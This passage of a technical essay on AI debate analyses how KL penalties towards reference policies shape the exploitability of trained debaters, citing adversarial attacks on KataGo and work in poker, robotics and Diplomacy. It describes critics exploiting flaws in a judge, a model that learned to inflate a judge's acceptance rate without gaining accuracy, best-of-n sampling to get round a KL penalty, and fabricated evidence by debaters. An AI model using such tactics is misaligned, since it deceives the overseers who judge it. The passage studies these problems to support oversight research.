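An honest policy can also be maximin, although honesty depends on what A asserts and maximin depends on how often the policy wins against the worst opponent in front of a particular judge. In the prime-counting debate, a debater that gives correct counts and always points to the false half is honest and has the best possible guarantee. When the reference is maximin, m can be p, so KL(m ‖ p) is zero and the bound gives zero exploitability for every α. If A's reference in the worked game replied plainly 1/7 of the time, A would keep its 62.9% whether α was 0.1 or 1,000.

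But a developer who fine-tunes a model on clear, accurate explanations probably won't get this kind of reference, because most such explanations come from settings where nobody was trying to trick the reader. The model may assert nothing false and still leave tricks unanswered, like the reference that replies plainly 95% of the time. The penalty then preserves both the model's honesty and this weakness.

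With a bad enough judge, the maximin strategy can itself be dishonest. If the judge believes fabricated quotations, A's best guarantee may require fabricating some. Write v_H for the highest guarantee among honest policies. An honest A's exploitability then has two parts:

e(x) = (v − v_H) + (v_H − g(x)).

The term v − v_H is the loss that A can't reduce in front of this judge without becoming dishonest. The term v_H − g(x) is the loss from tricks that A could answer honestly but doesn't. In the worked game both of A's replies are honest, so the entire 40-point loss comes from the second term. In a real debate, a developer who loosens α to recover this loss also makes it easier for A to learn dishonest replies that score better. Adding honest rebuttals to the reference avoids this problem, if the developer knows which tricks to expect.

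*Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* gives a bound that depends on the quality of the anchor. Both players have the same weight α. Let ε be the combined exploitability of the two references, meaning the most A could win against q minus the least A could win with p. At the regularized equilibrium, the two players' KL divergences add up to at most ε/α. Roughly, a player moves away from its reference only if the move wins more than it costs, and ε limits how much there is to win. Pinsker's inequality, which says that the total difference in probabilities between two distributions is at most √(2 · KL), converts this into a statement about payoffs. The combined exploitability of the equilibrium policies is at most

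ε + R · √(4ε/α),

where R is the largest absolute payoff. Subtracting a half from all the win rates leaves exploitability unchanged and makes R at most 1/2, so for debate the bound becomes ε + √(ε/α).

With α = 0.1, the bound is about 0.03 when the references' combined exploitability ε is 0.0001, and 0.33 when ε is 0.01. The references in the worked game have ε = 0.57, so the bound is useless there. This bound also falls as α rises, whereas the earlier bound usually rises. The two cover different risks, because a large α stops A from leaving its reference whether that reference is good or bad.

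The paper's small experiments show that anchoring can protect a player from exploitation. In rock-paper-scissors and a version of matching pennies, the starting policies had exploitability below 0.02. The researchers then retrained one player against a fixed belief about its opponent's behaviour. With a reference that moved with the policy, the player drifted towards the best response to that belief, which a different opponent could exploit. A fixed reference kept it near the equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, lower penalty weights let it drift further.

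*GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) reports what happens when the fixed reference isn't so good. Savcı trained agents by self-play on board games, froze them, and trained a new opponent against each. The table gives the new opponent's win rate, averaged over eight runs, so a lower number means a more robust agent.

| | Fixed reference | Running-average reference | No reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.79 |
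| Othello | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| Animal Shogi | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.25 |

A running-average reference follows the policy, so its pull fades as the policy settles, while a fixed reference keeps pulling. Animal Shogi, a miniature version of Japanese chess, comes closest to supporting the case against anchoring, since removing the fixed reference cut the new opponent's win rate from 87% to 25%. Ordinary self-play kept improving in that game without any penalty. In Connect Four and Othello, self-play without a penalty made little progress, and agents with no reference were about as exploitable as those with a fixed one, so just setting α to zero would not have helped.

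A running average may not fix the problem for debater A, though, because if training rewards a dishonest habit, the reference gradually acquires it too. Savcı's two players also shared one network and one penalty weight, so the experiments test the choice of reference, not the effect of unequal constraints.

### Whether B finds the winning reply

Suppose A is frozen and B has three options. B can concede, which never wins; make an ordinary objection, which wins 30% of the time; or use a judge exploit, an argument that takes advantage of a flaw in the judge and wins 90% of the time. B's reference policy gives these options probabilities of 0.9, 0.0999 and 0.0001, respectively. The best-response formula gives these results.

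| β | Concedes | Objects | Uses the exploit | B's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 13% | 0.02% | 4% |
| 0.2 | 66% | 33% | 0.7% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 24% | 54% | 22% | 36% |
| 0.05 | 0.01% | 0.6% | 99.4% | 90% |

The exploit becomes more common than the objection when

0.0001 · exp(0.9/β) = 0.0999 · exp(0.3/β),

which means 0.6/β = ln 999, or β ≈ 0.087. Everything here changes smoothly, but the odds depend exponentially on 1/β. Halving β from 0.2 to 0.1 multiplies the exploit's odds against the objection by 20, and halving it again multiplies them by about 400. A developer who tested at β = 0.2 would see the exploit about once in 150 debates and might well dismiss it as noise. At a quarter of that weight, B does almost nothing else.

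Making the exploit rarer in the reference doesn't change the crossover much. If its probability were one in a trillion instead of one in ten thousand, the crossover would move only to β ≈ 0.024.

This calculation assumes that training finds the optimum, but training can't reinforce an argument that B never produces. If B samples 100,000 critiques from its reference, it will hit a one-in-ten-thousand exploit about ten times and a one-in-a-trillion exploit almost certainly never. So rarity is better protection in practice than the formula suggests, though still not very reliable. Half-formed versions of the exploit may win occasionally and lead B to the full version, and someone who already knows the exploit can put it in B's training data.

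If A is still training, B can do better than best-respond to A's current policy, because it can choose its own policy with A's likely reaction in mind. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (Milec, Černý and colleagues, 2020) analyzes this problem for a fully rational player facing an opponent that follows a quantal response rule. In debate terms, B has no penalty and A has a positive α with a uniform reference. The paper distinguishes two solutions. In a quantal Nash equilibrium, B's policy is a best response to A's current policy. In a quantal Stackelberg equilibrium, B commits to a policy chosen in anticipation of how A will adjust to it.

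The distinction makes no difference to what either player can secure in a zero-sum game between two perfectly rational players, but it can matter a lot against a quantal player. Milec and colleagues prove that the rational player can do worse in the quantal Nash equilibrium than with its ordinary Nash strategy. The best commitment may also include options that do worse than some alternative whatever the other player does, because using them changes how that player reacts.

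The same gap appears in the worked game, even though A's reference there isn't uniform. At α = 0.1 and β = 0, A wins 62.9% at the equilibrium. If B commits to using the trick 61% of the time, A still replies plainly 66% of the time and wins only 51%. B gains by using the trick less often, as the opponent with β = 0.05 did, but here it does so on purpose.

Milec and colleagues prove that finding the best commitment is NP-hard in zero-sum games with several turns and hidden information when the other player follows the exponential choice rule. Unless P = NP, no algorithm solves every such game in polynomial time. They also prove that finding a quantal Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-hard, like finding an ordinary Nash equilibrium. That result doesn't make a one-round debate hard to solve, since maximizing g(x) − α · KL(x ‖ p) is a concave problem.

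None of this protects a frozen A, because when A doesn't react, B has only an ordinary one-player optimization problem to solve. Even against an A that still adapts, B needs only a good commitment, not the best one, and Milec and colleagues find several approximate methods that work well in practice.

Those methods make the exploiter easier to exploit. In a seven-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel, with almost 100 million possible histories, a near-equilibrium strategy earned 1.19 points above the value of the game against the quantal player and had an exploitability of 0.12. A strategy tuned to the quantal player earned 2.36 but had an exploitability of 4.05. A strategy trained partly against a rational opponent too earned 2.41 and had an exploitability of 3.85. So a debater B that specializes in beating an anchored A may be easy for some other debater to beat. A can't take advantage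 of this while its penalty keeps it from changing its replies.

### Whether the judge rewards it

In the worked game, the trick wins only because the judge falls for it. A perfect judge would give it no credit, so A's plain replies would be safe. Critics in debate training have learned to exploit their judges, and similar exploitation happens without debate.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a model on grade-school mathematics problems, using its own verdicts as the reward. The model had to answer without writing out its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. After training, the judge accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, while true accuracy stayed near 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the inflation disappeared. A panel of judges from three model families, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, still passed 55% of the wrong answers.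 The effect also appeared without any training, when the model sampled many answers and submitted the one the judge liked best. An opponent in a debate could use this method to bypass a KL penalty completely.

The most effective remedy was to make the judge write down its own answer before using the one under review. This cut the share of wrong answers it accepted to 1.2%, from 71.9% when it was only asked to recompute the solution while checking. A judge that solves the problem independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself, so its false acceptance rate is at most its own error rate on those problems, about 7% here.

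This would remove many judge exploits on problems the judge can solve. But debate is meant for questions the judge can't solve, where the limit is much weaker. A judge that gets 70% of such questions wrong could accept up to 70% of false answers without violating the limit. The judge might still be able to check small steps this way, which is closer to what debate asks of it.

### Frozen Go programs

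The best evidence that opponents can find such weaknesses comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They kept KataGo fixed and trained an adversary program in games against it, using only the adversary's moves as training data. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies but had no access to the network's weights. It started from random play and faced successively stronger versions of KataGo.

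Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. It was trained with 0.13% of KataGo's training compute and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then blocked this strategy by hard-coding when KataGo could pass, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. Repeating the attack produced a different adversary, which gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% until just before the capture. This second adversary was trained with about 14% of KataGo's training compute, and it loses to amateurs.

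So KataGo's strength against normal opponents was a poor guide to the result it could guarantee against any opponent. The trick was also simple enough for a person to use. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. The original adversary won none of its 50 games against a later network that searched only 32 positions per move. After more training against the new networks, the adversary won 47% of games against the same network when it searched 4,096 positions per move.

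Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of that defence and two others, and adversaries could still beat all of them. One of the other two alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, and the defender played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the network's design.

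| Frozen program | Positions searched per move | Win rate of an opponent trained to beat it |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | none | 100% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo trained on attack positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo trained on attack positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo trained on attack positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
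| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows aren't a ranking of the defences, because the adversaries, their training budgets and the amount of search all differ. The 91% came from a new trick in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and the other successful attacks on the defended programs were variations on the ring. The opponent that won 81% after the nine rounds won only 4% when the defender searched 4,096 positions, so the defences did make attacks harder. (KataGo has since released stronger transformer networks, according to AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, so all these figures are for older designs.)

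An anchored debater resembles a frozen Go program facing an opponent that can learn, but freezing is more extreme. An anchored A still changes during training whenever a reply wins often enough to outweigh the penalty, though after deployment both are fixed.

The comparison is weaker in other ways. Go has no judge, so KataGo clearly lost those games, while a debater can lose despite having the better argument. KataGo's developers could also train it to play any move that won, without the limits that honesty puts on a debater, which ought to make Go easier to defend. But an honest debater may have an advantage with no equivalent in Go, if refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

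The Go results also suggest that lowering α wouldn't be enough. KataGo was trained to win, without a penalty holding it near an honest reference, and it still failed to find a policy with a good guarantee. In the worked game, A becomes unexploitable once α falls below 0.106, but that calculation assumes that training finds the best penalized policy. In real training, A could have a small penalty and still never learn the rebuttal because it rarely encountered the trick.

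Defending against a single known attack took much less compute than finding a new one. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders. A developer who discovers a trick can therefore probably teach A to answer it, as long as α is small enough for A to learn the answer or the developer adds the answer to the reference. The developer would have to do this again for each new trick.

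## An opponent constrained in training and free in use

When B has no penalty in training, A can't end up more exploitable than its reference. This is no longer guaranteed if B has a penalty while A trains and B's penalty is removed later.

Which attacks A practises against depends on whether B is free during A's training or only afterwards. If B is free during training, it uses its best attacks, A loses debates to them, and A shifts towards replies that answer them, as far as α allows. If B is freed only afterwards, its penalty discourages those attacks during training, so A has little reason to learn the answers. A eventually faces an opponent with no penalty in both cases, so evidence about one is easily mistaken for evidence about the other.

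Developers have good reason to restrain B in training, because A doesn't learn much if it loses no matter what it writes. In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a critic with no word limit soon won almost every debate because the judge favoured long critiques.

### What B's penalty adds to the bound

Suppose both debaters train to the regularized equilibrium (x*, y*). We then freeze A's policy and remove B's penalty. Let j be B's best reply to x*, so that A wins g(x*) against j, and let m again be a maximin strategy.

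A had no reason to switch to m during training, and m wins at least v against any B. So

u(x*, y*) − α · KL(x* ‖ p) ≥ u(m, y*) − α · KL(m ‖ p) ≥ v − α · KL(m ‖ p).

B had no reason to switch to using j every time, which would have put it ln(1/q(j)) nats from its reference. So

u(x*, y*) + β · KL(y* ‖ q) ≤ g(x*) + β · ln(1/q(j)).

Dropping the two KL terms on the left-hand sides only weakens the inequalities. Combining them gives

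e(x*) = v − g(x*) ≤ α · KL(m ‖ p) + β · ln(1/q(j)).

The α term is the penalty A would have incurred for playing a maximin strategy. The β term is the penalty B would have incurred for using its best attack in every debate. B holds back from that attack in training if the extra wins are worth less than the penalty, but it can take those wins from A after training, when the penalty no longer applies. A closely related theorem by Jacob and colleagues limits how much either player could gain by changing strategy while the other does not, whereas A's exploitability can be as large as the two gains combined.

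Exploitability can't exceed v, so the bound is uninformative whenever its right-hand side is larger than v. In the worked game with plain replies, rebuttals and tricks, B's reference uses the trick 1% of the time, so the β term is 4.6β. At α = 0.1, the α term is 0.22, and the bound is informative only if β is below about 0.09. At α = 1, it is uninformative for every β.

For text, as with A's rebuttals, the relevant probability is that of a kind of argument, not its exact wording. If B's reference makes a certain false accusation once in 10,000 critiques, the β term is 9.2β, which is 9 points at β = 0.01 and 92 points at β = 0.1. If the reference never makes the accusation, the term is infinite for every positive β. An infinite term is correct here because a penalized B would never use the accusation in training, but a different model could use it later.

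Rarity therefore works against A here, because A has hardly seen a rare attack in training.

The gap between A's win rate in training and its guarantee also has an exact formula. By the best-response formula, ln(y*(j)/q(j)) equals B's payoff from j divided by β, plus a constant. Subtracting the average over y* removes the constant and leaves

u(x*, y*) − g(x*) = β · [ ln( y*(j)/q(j) ) − KL(y* ‖ q) ].

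So in principle a developer can tell how dangerous an argument is from how much training raised its probability, even if B still hardly uses it. In the worked game with α = 0.1 and β = 1, training raises the trick from 1% to 1.8% of debates. The log ratio is 0.586 and the KL divergence is 0.003, from which the developer can predict that A's win rate will fall by 58 points once B is free. In real training, noise could easily hide such a small change in a rare argument, and the developer would have to think of the argument before measuring it.

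### The worked game after B loses its penalty

This table gives the win rate of a frozen A against a free B in the worked game. The columns show B's penalty weight while A was training.

| | β = 1 | β = 0.17 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 0.221 | 0.224 | 0.233 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| α = 0.1 | 0.204 | 0.217 | 0.299 | 0.436 | 0.629 |
| α = 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.366 | 0.497 | 0.629 |

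When A trains against B with β = 1 and then faces a free B, its win rate falls from 0.788 to 0.204 at α = 0.1, and from 0.782 to 0.221 at α = 1. A's untrained reference has a win rate of 0.225 against a free B, so training made A slightly worse against it.

This happens because A learns to exploit B's restraint. In training, B is fair 98% of the time, and against that mixture the plain reply wins 79% of debates and the rebuttal wins 60%. At α = 1, the 19-point difference multiplies A's odds of replying plainly by only 1.2. At α = 0.1, where A is lightly anchored, it multiplies them by 6.5, and A's use of the rebuttal, the only reply that works against a trick, drops from 5% of debates to 0.8%.

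With a lighter anchor, A therefore loses less than 2 points if β was 1 in training, but gains 39 points if B was free in training. The effect changes sign at β ≈ 0.154. At that weight, if A plays its reference, B uses just enough tricks to make A's two replies win equally often, so A gains nothing by moving away from its reference, whatever its own weight is. Training makes A more exploitable than its reference when β is larger than this, and less exploitable when β is smaller.

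Lowering α does little harm here only because A's reference was already bad and contained few rebuttals to lose. Suppose instead that A's reference is the maximin mixture, which replies plainly 1/7 of the time, and that β = 1 in training.

| | A's win rate in training | A's win rate against a free B |
|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| α = 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.44 |

The lighter anchor now does 7 points better in training but 18 points worse afterwards, so a developer who chose α by training win rate would pick the wrong anchor.

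Someone using B can lower A's win rate without retraining B. At α = 0.1 and β = 1, B's trained policy uses the trick in 1.8% of critiques, so a batch of 100 critiques has an 84% chance of including it at least once. Sampling 100 critiques, scoring them with a copy of the judge and submitting the highest-scoring one would cut A's win rate from 79% to about 30%.

### Freeing the adversary gradually

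Removing B's penalty from the start is one remedy, but A may then lose too consistently to learn. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (Reddi, Tölle and colleagues, 2023) proposes Quantal Adversarial RL, which starts with a heavily constrained adversary and loosens the constraint as the other player improves. In its tasks, the protagonist, in A's position, controls a simulated robot, and the adversary, in B's, pushes on parts of it. Each player receives a separately weighted bonus for random behaviour, which is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a uniform reference.

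The algorithm draws the adversary's weight from a distribution whose mean starts at 0.05 and moves towards 0.001. At each update it brings the distribution as close to the target as it can without moving it more than 0.5 nats or letting the protagonist's expected total reward fall below a threshold. If the reward does fall below the threshold, the adversary's weight stays the same or goes back up.

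For the final test, Reddi and colleagues froze the protagonist and trained a new adversary against it. They also tested the protagonist without an adversary on robots with altered properties such as mass and friction. The table compares average results on 15 tasks with those of an agent that trained without an adversary.

| Adversary during training | Against a new adversary | With altered physical properties |
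|---|---|---|
| Weight lowered gradually | +4.2% | +48.7% |
| Full strength from the start | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| Force limit raised as the protagonist improved | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| Force limit raised on a fixed schedule | −18.0% | +11.7% |

Protagonists trained against a full-strength adversary did worse against new adversaries than protagonists trained without one. In one task with rare rewards, the strong adversary could easily stop the protagonist from earning any reward. Agents whose adversaries had a gradually rising force limit did even worse, so gradual change wasn't enough by itself.

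A's equilibrium policy is unique when α is positive, so in theory A should end up with the same policy whether β is lowered to 0 gradually or set to 0 from the start. The gradual curriculum helps by making that policy easier to learn.

The main drawback is the tuning required. Reddi and colleagues set a reward threshold between 1 and 2,000 for each kind of robot and chose the adversary's maximum force by hand. If the weight fell too quickly, the protagonist couldn't adapt, and if it fell too slowly, the adversary was still restrained when training ended. But the same step size worked for every task.

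No published work seems to have tested this curriculum in debate, where choosing the threshold would be harder. In the worked game at α = 0.1, A's equilibrium win rate falls from 79% at β = 1 to about 51% near β = 0.07, then rises to 63% at β = 0. If the developer required A to win at least 60% of debates, the curriculum would stall between β = 0.17 and β = 0.1, and A would then win at most 30% of debates against a free B. The threshold has to be low enough for A to get through the dip. Because A's reward in debate is the judge's verdict, A could also stay above the threshold by gaming the judge.

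Even without a penalty, B can be a weak training opponent if it learns too slowly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) recommends updating B several times for every update to A, which would keep B closer to its best reply. The recommendation follows from the protocol's leader–follower structure, in which A commits first. The extra updates would require more compute.

### Training against a range of weights

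Developers can also train A against opponents with different weights throughout training, instead of changing B's weight over time. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) does this for the seven-player game of Diplomacy without negotiation. Its method, DiL-piKL, extends the algorithm of Jacob and colleagues, which penalizes departures from a policy that imitates human players, by having each player draw its penalty weight from a distribution on every iteration of the calculation. Every player knows the distribution.

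Bakhtin and colleagues used this method to train two versions of an agent called Diplodocus by self-play. In training, the players' weights were either 0.0001 or 0.1 for Diplodocus-Low, and either 0.01 or 0.1 for Diplodocus-High. When choosing a move in a real game, both versions compute an equilibrium in which each player's weight is equally likely to be 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1. They then make their own move with a weight of 0.0001, except on the first turn, when they use larger weights to get more varied and human-like openings. Diplodocus therefore plays as a loosely constrained player among others who don't know how loosely constrained it is.

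BRBot, one of the comparison agents, is close to a free A that trained against a heavily constrained B. It was trained the same way, but without a penalty and with the other six players held almost exactly to the human-imitation policy. Another agent, DORA, learned by self-play without a penalty or human data. The table gives average scores in games with a varied pool of AI agents and in a tournament with 62 people. An equal share would be 14.3%.

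| Agent | Pool of AI agents | Human tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% | 26% |
| Diplodocus-High | 28% | 27% |
| BRBot | 18% | 23% |
| DORA | 13% | 13% |

The pool results have standard errors of about 1 point, so Diplodocus clearly leads BRBot there. In the tournament, each agent played only 50 games and the standard errors are 3 or 4 points. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the tournament results alone don't clearly separate the two agents. They attribute Diplodocus's success partly to less overfitting. People make very bad moves less often than the imitation policy does, so a best response to that policy relies on mistakes that real opponents may not make. A has the same problem when it drops its rebuttals because B rarely uses tricks.

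These scores are averages over opponents that already existed or volunteered, so they don't show how Diplodocus would do against an agent trained to beat it. Diplomacy also rewards cooperation, so staying close to human play probably helps partly by making the agent a better partner, a benefit that has no counterpart in debate.

Drawing weights at random adds little computation compared with the rest of the method, which solves for an equilibrium over up to 30 candidate moves per player on every turn. A debate version could skip that search, but it would need either several critics or one critic that can play at different weights. Reddi and colleagues built an adversary of the second kind by giving the network its weight as an input. No published debate experiment appears to have trained A against critics with a range of KL weights.

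### Mixing a constrained opponent with a free one

In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) look for a way to exploit an opponent whose habits they know roughly, without losing badly if they are wrong. They modify the game so that the opponent must follow a fixed model of those habits in a set share of games and can play freely in the rest. The player's strategy in the equilibrium of this modified game is called a restricted Nash response. It is an ordinary equilibrium strategy when the share is zero and a best response to the model when the share is one.

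They prove that no strategy with the same or lower exploitability does better against the model than the restricted Nash response. In the games where the opponent is free, it plays the reply that is worst for the player, so the player gets the value of the game minus the exploitability of the restricted Nash response. Any strategy that is no more exploitable does at least as well in those games. If it also did better against the model, it would do better overall, which is impossible because the restricted Nash response is a best response to the whole mixture.

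Johanson and colleagues tested the method in two-player limit Texas Hold'em, measuring winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player who always folds loses 750. The table shows one near-equilibrium strategy and two strategies computed to beat a weak program called A60.

| Strategy | Against A60 | Average against eight programs | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate best response to A60 | 2,170 | −142 | −701 |
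| Restricted Nash response to A60 | 582 | 78 | −45 |
| Near-equilibrium | 93 | 56 | 0 |

The restricted response gave up almost three quarters of the winnings from A60, but it won six times as much as the near-equilibrium strategy and never lost badly. Johanson and colleagues chose the share so that the response's exploitability would be about 100.

How much free play A needs depends on its anchor. In the worked game, suppose B plays its reference policy in some debates and plays freely in the others.

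| Share of debates in which B is free | A's guaranteed win rate at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.30 |
| 75% | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.63 |

Without a penalty, A would reach a guarantee of 0.63 as long as B was free in at least 28% of debates. Below that share, A would always reply plainly and its guarantee would fall to 0.20. With a penalty, A responds only to the average advantage of the rebuttal, and debates against the constrained B reduce that average. A therefore needs more practice against a free opponent if it is anchored than if it is not.

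The best share of free play also depends on what the developer wants to maximize. Milec and colleagues used a version of this method in which the constrained part of the opponent follows a quantal response rule, and their algorithm adjusted the share to win as much as possible from the quantal opponent. That may be why their Goofspiel strategy was only slightly less exploitable than the one tuned purely to the quantal opponent. A developer who cares about A's guarantee would want a larger share of free play than their algorithm produces.

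Computing a restricted Nash response for a simplified poker game with about 6 billion states took less than a day on one processor, but getting a good model of the opponent was harder. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, found that with fewer than 100,000 observed games, giving the model more weight made the response more exploitable and less profitable against the real opponent. Even a million games of the opponent playing itself were no use, because they never reached many of the positions that mattered, and the model's predictions there were guesses. Observing the opponent against a program that called and raised at random worked much better. This is less of a problem for a debate developer, because B's reference is a model that can reply to any argument.

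A mixture like this would be fairly easy to set up in debate, but no published test of one has turned up. In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, training with fixed critics alone did no better than training with no critic. This suggests that most of any benefit would have to come from the free part of the mixture, but a free critic may learn to exploit the judge.

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) adds a check to restricted responses. The agent starts with an equilibrium strategy in a small poker game, watches its opponent, and computes a restricted response to any habit it can confirm. Before playing the new strategy, it calculates exactly how much a perfect opponent could win from it, and rejects the strategy if that amount exceeds a set budget.

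One of their tests closely matches a B that is constrained only at first. The opponent began with exploitable habits, waited for the agent to adapt, then switched to the best reply. The agent lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand with a budget of 0.15 chips per hand, and 1.25 without a budget.

Their results also show that mixing two finished strategies is a poor substitute for training against a mixed opponent. An agent that played a best response to its opponent model half the time and the equilibrium strategy otherwise had an exploitability as high as 2.04. The restricted response, trained against an opponent that followed the same model half the time, had an exploitability of at most 0.143 and won almost as much from the test opponents. A developer probably can't make an over-specialized debater safe by alternating it with a cautious one.

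The check takes about three milliseconds in the main game, which has 288 distinct decision points, but nobody can do the same calculation for a language model.

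## When the two debaters have different references

A developer who wants B to attack harder in training can lower B's penalty weight β. The developer can also keep β the same and choose a model that already misleads people as B's reference, since a penalty towards that model does little to stop B from misleading the judge.

For the same reason, two debaters with equal weights can face very unequal constraints. In the worked game, B's trick beats A's plain reply 80% of the time and loses to A's rebuttal 70% of the time. So far, B's reference has used the trick in 1% of debates, as a model fine-tuned to argue honestly might. A neutral reference, such as a general-purpose model asked for criticism, might use it in 30% of debates, and a reference already inclined to mislead might use it in 60%. The table gives B's KL divergence, in nats, when B uses the trick more often than each reference does.

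| Trick's share in B's reference | B uses it half the time | B uses it every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (honest) | 1.61 | 4.61 |
| 30% (neutral) | 0.09 | 1.20 |
| 60% (inclined to mislead) | 0.02 | 0.51 |

With one nat of KL divergence from its reference, B can raise its rate of using the trick from 1% of debates to 36%, or from 30% to 96%. If the reference uses the trick in 60% of debates, B can use it in every debate with a divergence of about half a nat. The weight β sets the penalty per nat, but how much B can increase its use of the trick with each nat depends on the reference.

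### How B's reference changes what A learns

Suppose α = 0.1 and β = 1, A's reference still uses the rebuttal 5% of the time, and both debaters train to equilibrium. The last column gives the frozen A's win rate against a B with no penalty.

| Trick's share in B's reference | Trick's share after training | A's use of the rebuttal | A's win rate in training | A's guaranteed win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
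| 1% | 2% | 1% | 0.788 | 0.204 |
| 30% | 42% | 12% | 0.560 | 0.259 |
| 60% | 67% | 43% | 0.515 | 0.417 |

A's guarantee is worse when A does better in training. When B starts from the honest reference, A almost stops using the rebuttal, as before. When B starts from the neutral reference, the rebuttal wins 64% of training debates and the plain reply wins 55%, which raises A's use of the rebuttal slightly. When B starts from the misleading reference, the rebuttal wins 67% and the plain reply 40%, and A uses the rebuttal in almost half of its debates.

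Training makes A more exploitable than its own reference, which guarantees 22.5%, when B's reference uses the trick less than about 19% of the time, and less exploitable above that share. But A can only improve if it is anchored loosely enough to respond. At α = 1, the three guarantees are 22.1%, 22.8% and 23.3%, so a heavily anchored A learns almost nothing even when it meets the trick in two debates out of three.

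In this small game, changing B's reference has the same effect as changing B's KL weight, β. An honest B with β = 0.121 would reach the same equilibrium as the neutral B with β = 1, and an honest B with β = 0.056 would match the misleading one. In a real debate the two changes differ, because lowering β weakens the penalty on every argument, including judge exploits that nobody has thought of. At β = 0.056, training can multiply the odds of one argument against another by almost 60 million, compared with at most 2.7 at β = 1. A misleading reference with a large weight therefore exposes A almost only to the tricks that the developer put into the reference. This protects the judge, but it gives A little practice against tricks that the developer didn't anticipate.

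### Arguments missing from a reference

A debater with a positive penalty weight never learns an argument that its reference never uses. If B's reference never used the trick, A would therefore never encounter it in training, and A's guarantee would be 0.204. The 1% reference gives the same guarantee to three decimal places, so a reference that occasionally misleads is no better for A's training than one that never does.

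A missing rebuttal is more harmful. If A's reference never gives the rebuttal, then unless α = 0, A replies plainly in every debate and its guarantee is 20%, whatever B does in training. A rare rebuttal is much less of a problem in theory. If B has no penalty in training, A still reaches its maximin mixture at α ≈ 0.032 when its reference gives the rebuttal once in a million debates, and at α ≈ 0.017 when it does so once in a trillion. In practice, though, training would almost never sample such a rebuttal.

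Language models give every next token a positive probability, so a probability of exactly zero arises only when developers filter the output or cut off unlikely tokens during sampling, but probabilities near zero are common. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker model to write requests that would fool a defender model. The safety-tuned version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, refused to play the attacker, so they started the attacker from a version without the refusals. Both players had a penalty weight of 0.1. If the attacker's reference had been the model that refused, the same weight would have nearly banned attacking.

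The next table shows A's guaranteed win rate after training in the worked game as both references vary, again at α = 0.1 and β = 1.

| Rebuttal's share in A's reference | B's reference tricks 1% | B's reference tricks 30% | B's reference tricks 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 5% | 0.204 | 0.259 | 0.417 |
| 30% | 0.231 | 0.415 | 0.602 |

A reference that gives the rebuttal 30% of the time guarantees A 35% before any training, but training against an honest B cuts this guarantee to 23%. Adding rebuttals to A's reference is therefore not enough if B gives A no reason to keep using them. When the reference includes rebuttals and B does give A a reason to keep using them, A's guarantee comes within three points of the value of the game.

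*Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* treats the low probability of unfamiliar actions as an advantage. It studies players who learn from a fixed set of recorded games and so often greatly overestimate how well rare actions do. Other methods correct these estimates with hand-tuned deductions. The paper shows that a KL penalty can replace the deductions, because an action that the reference almost never takes stays rare even if its estimated value is high. In debate, the penalty would hold back B's judge exploits, but it would hold back A's rebuttal just as firmly.

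The protection also weakens quickly as the weight falls. The paper's guarantee requires the recorded games to cover cases where either player departs from equilibrium while the other keeps to it, but a collection of polite, honest debates would contain few examples of B departing to try a trick.

A reference meant to be honest may also give some probability to dishonest behaviour. A perfectly honest debater would fabricate evidence with probability zero, so a KL penalty towards its policy would rule fabrication out. But developers have only a model that predicts what such a debater would write. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) argues that a KL penalty towards a model that merely predicts a trusted policy is not a reliable constraint. When α is small, fabrication can become common in the trained debater even if the reference gives it a one-in-a-million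 chance.

### Prompts and trained habits

Two sets of experiments seem to disagree about how long a bad starting behaviour lasts.

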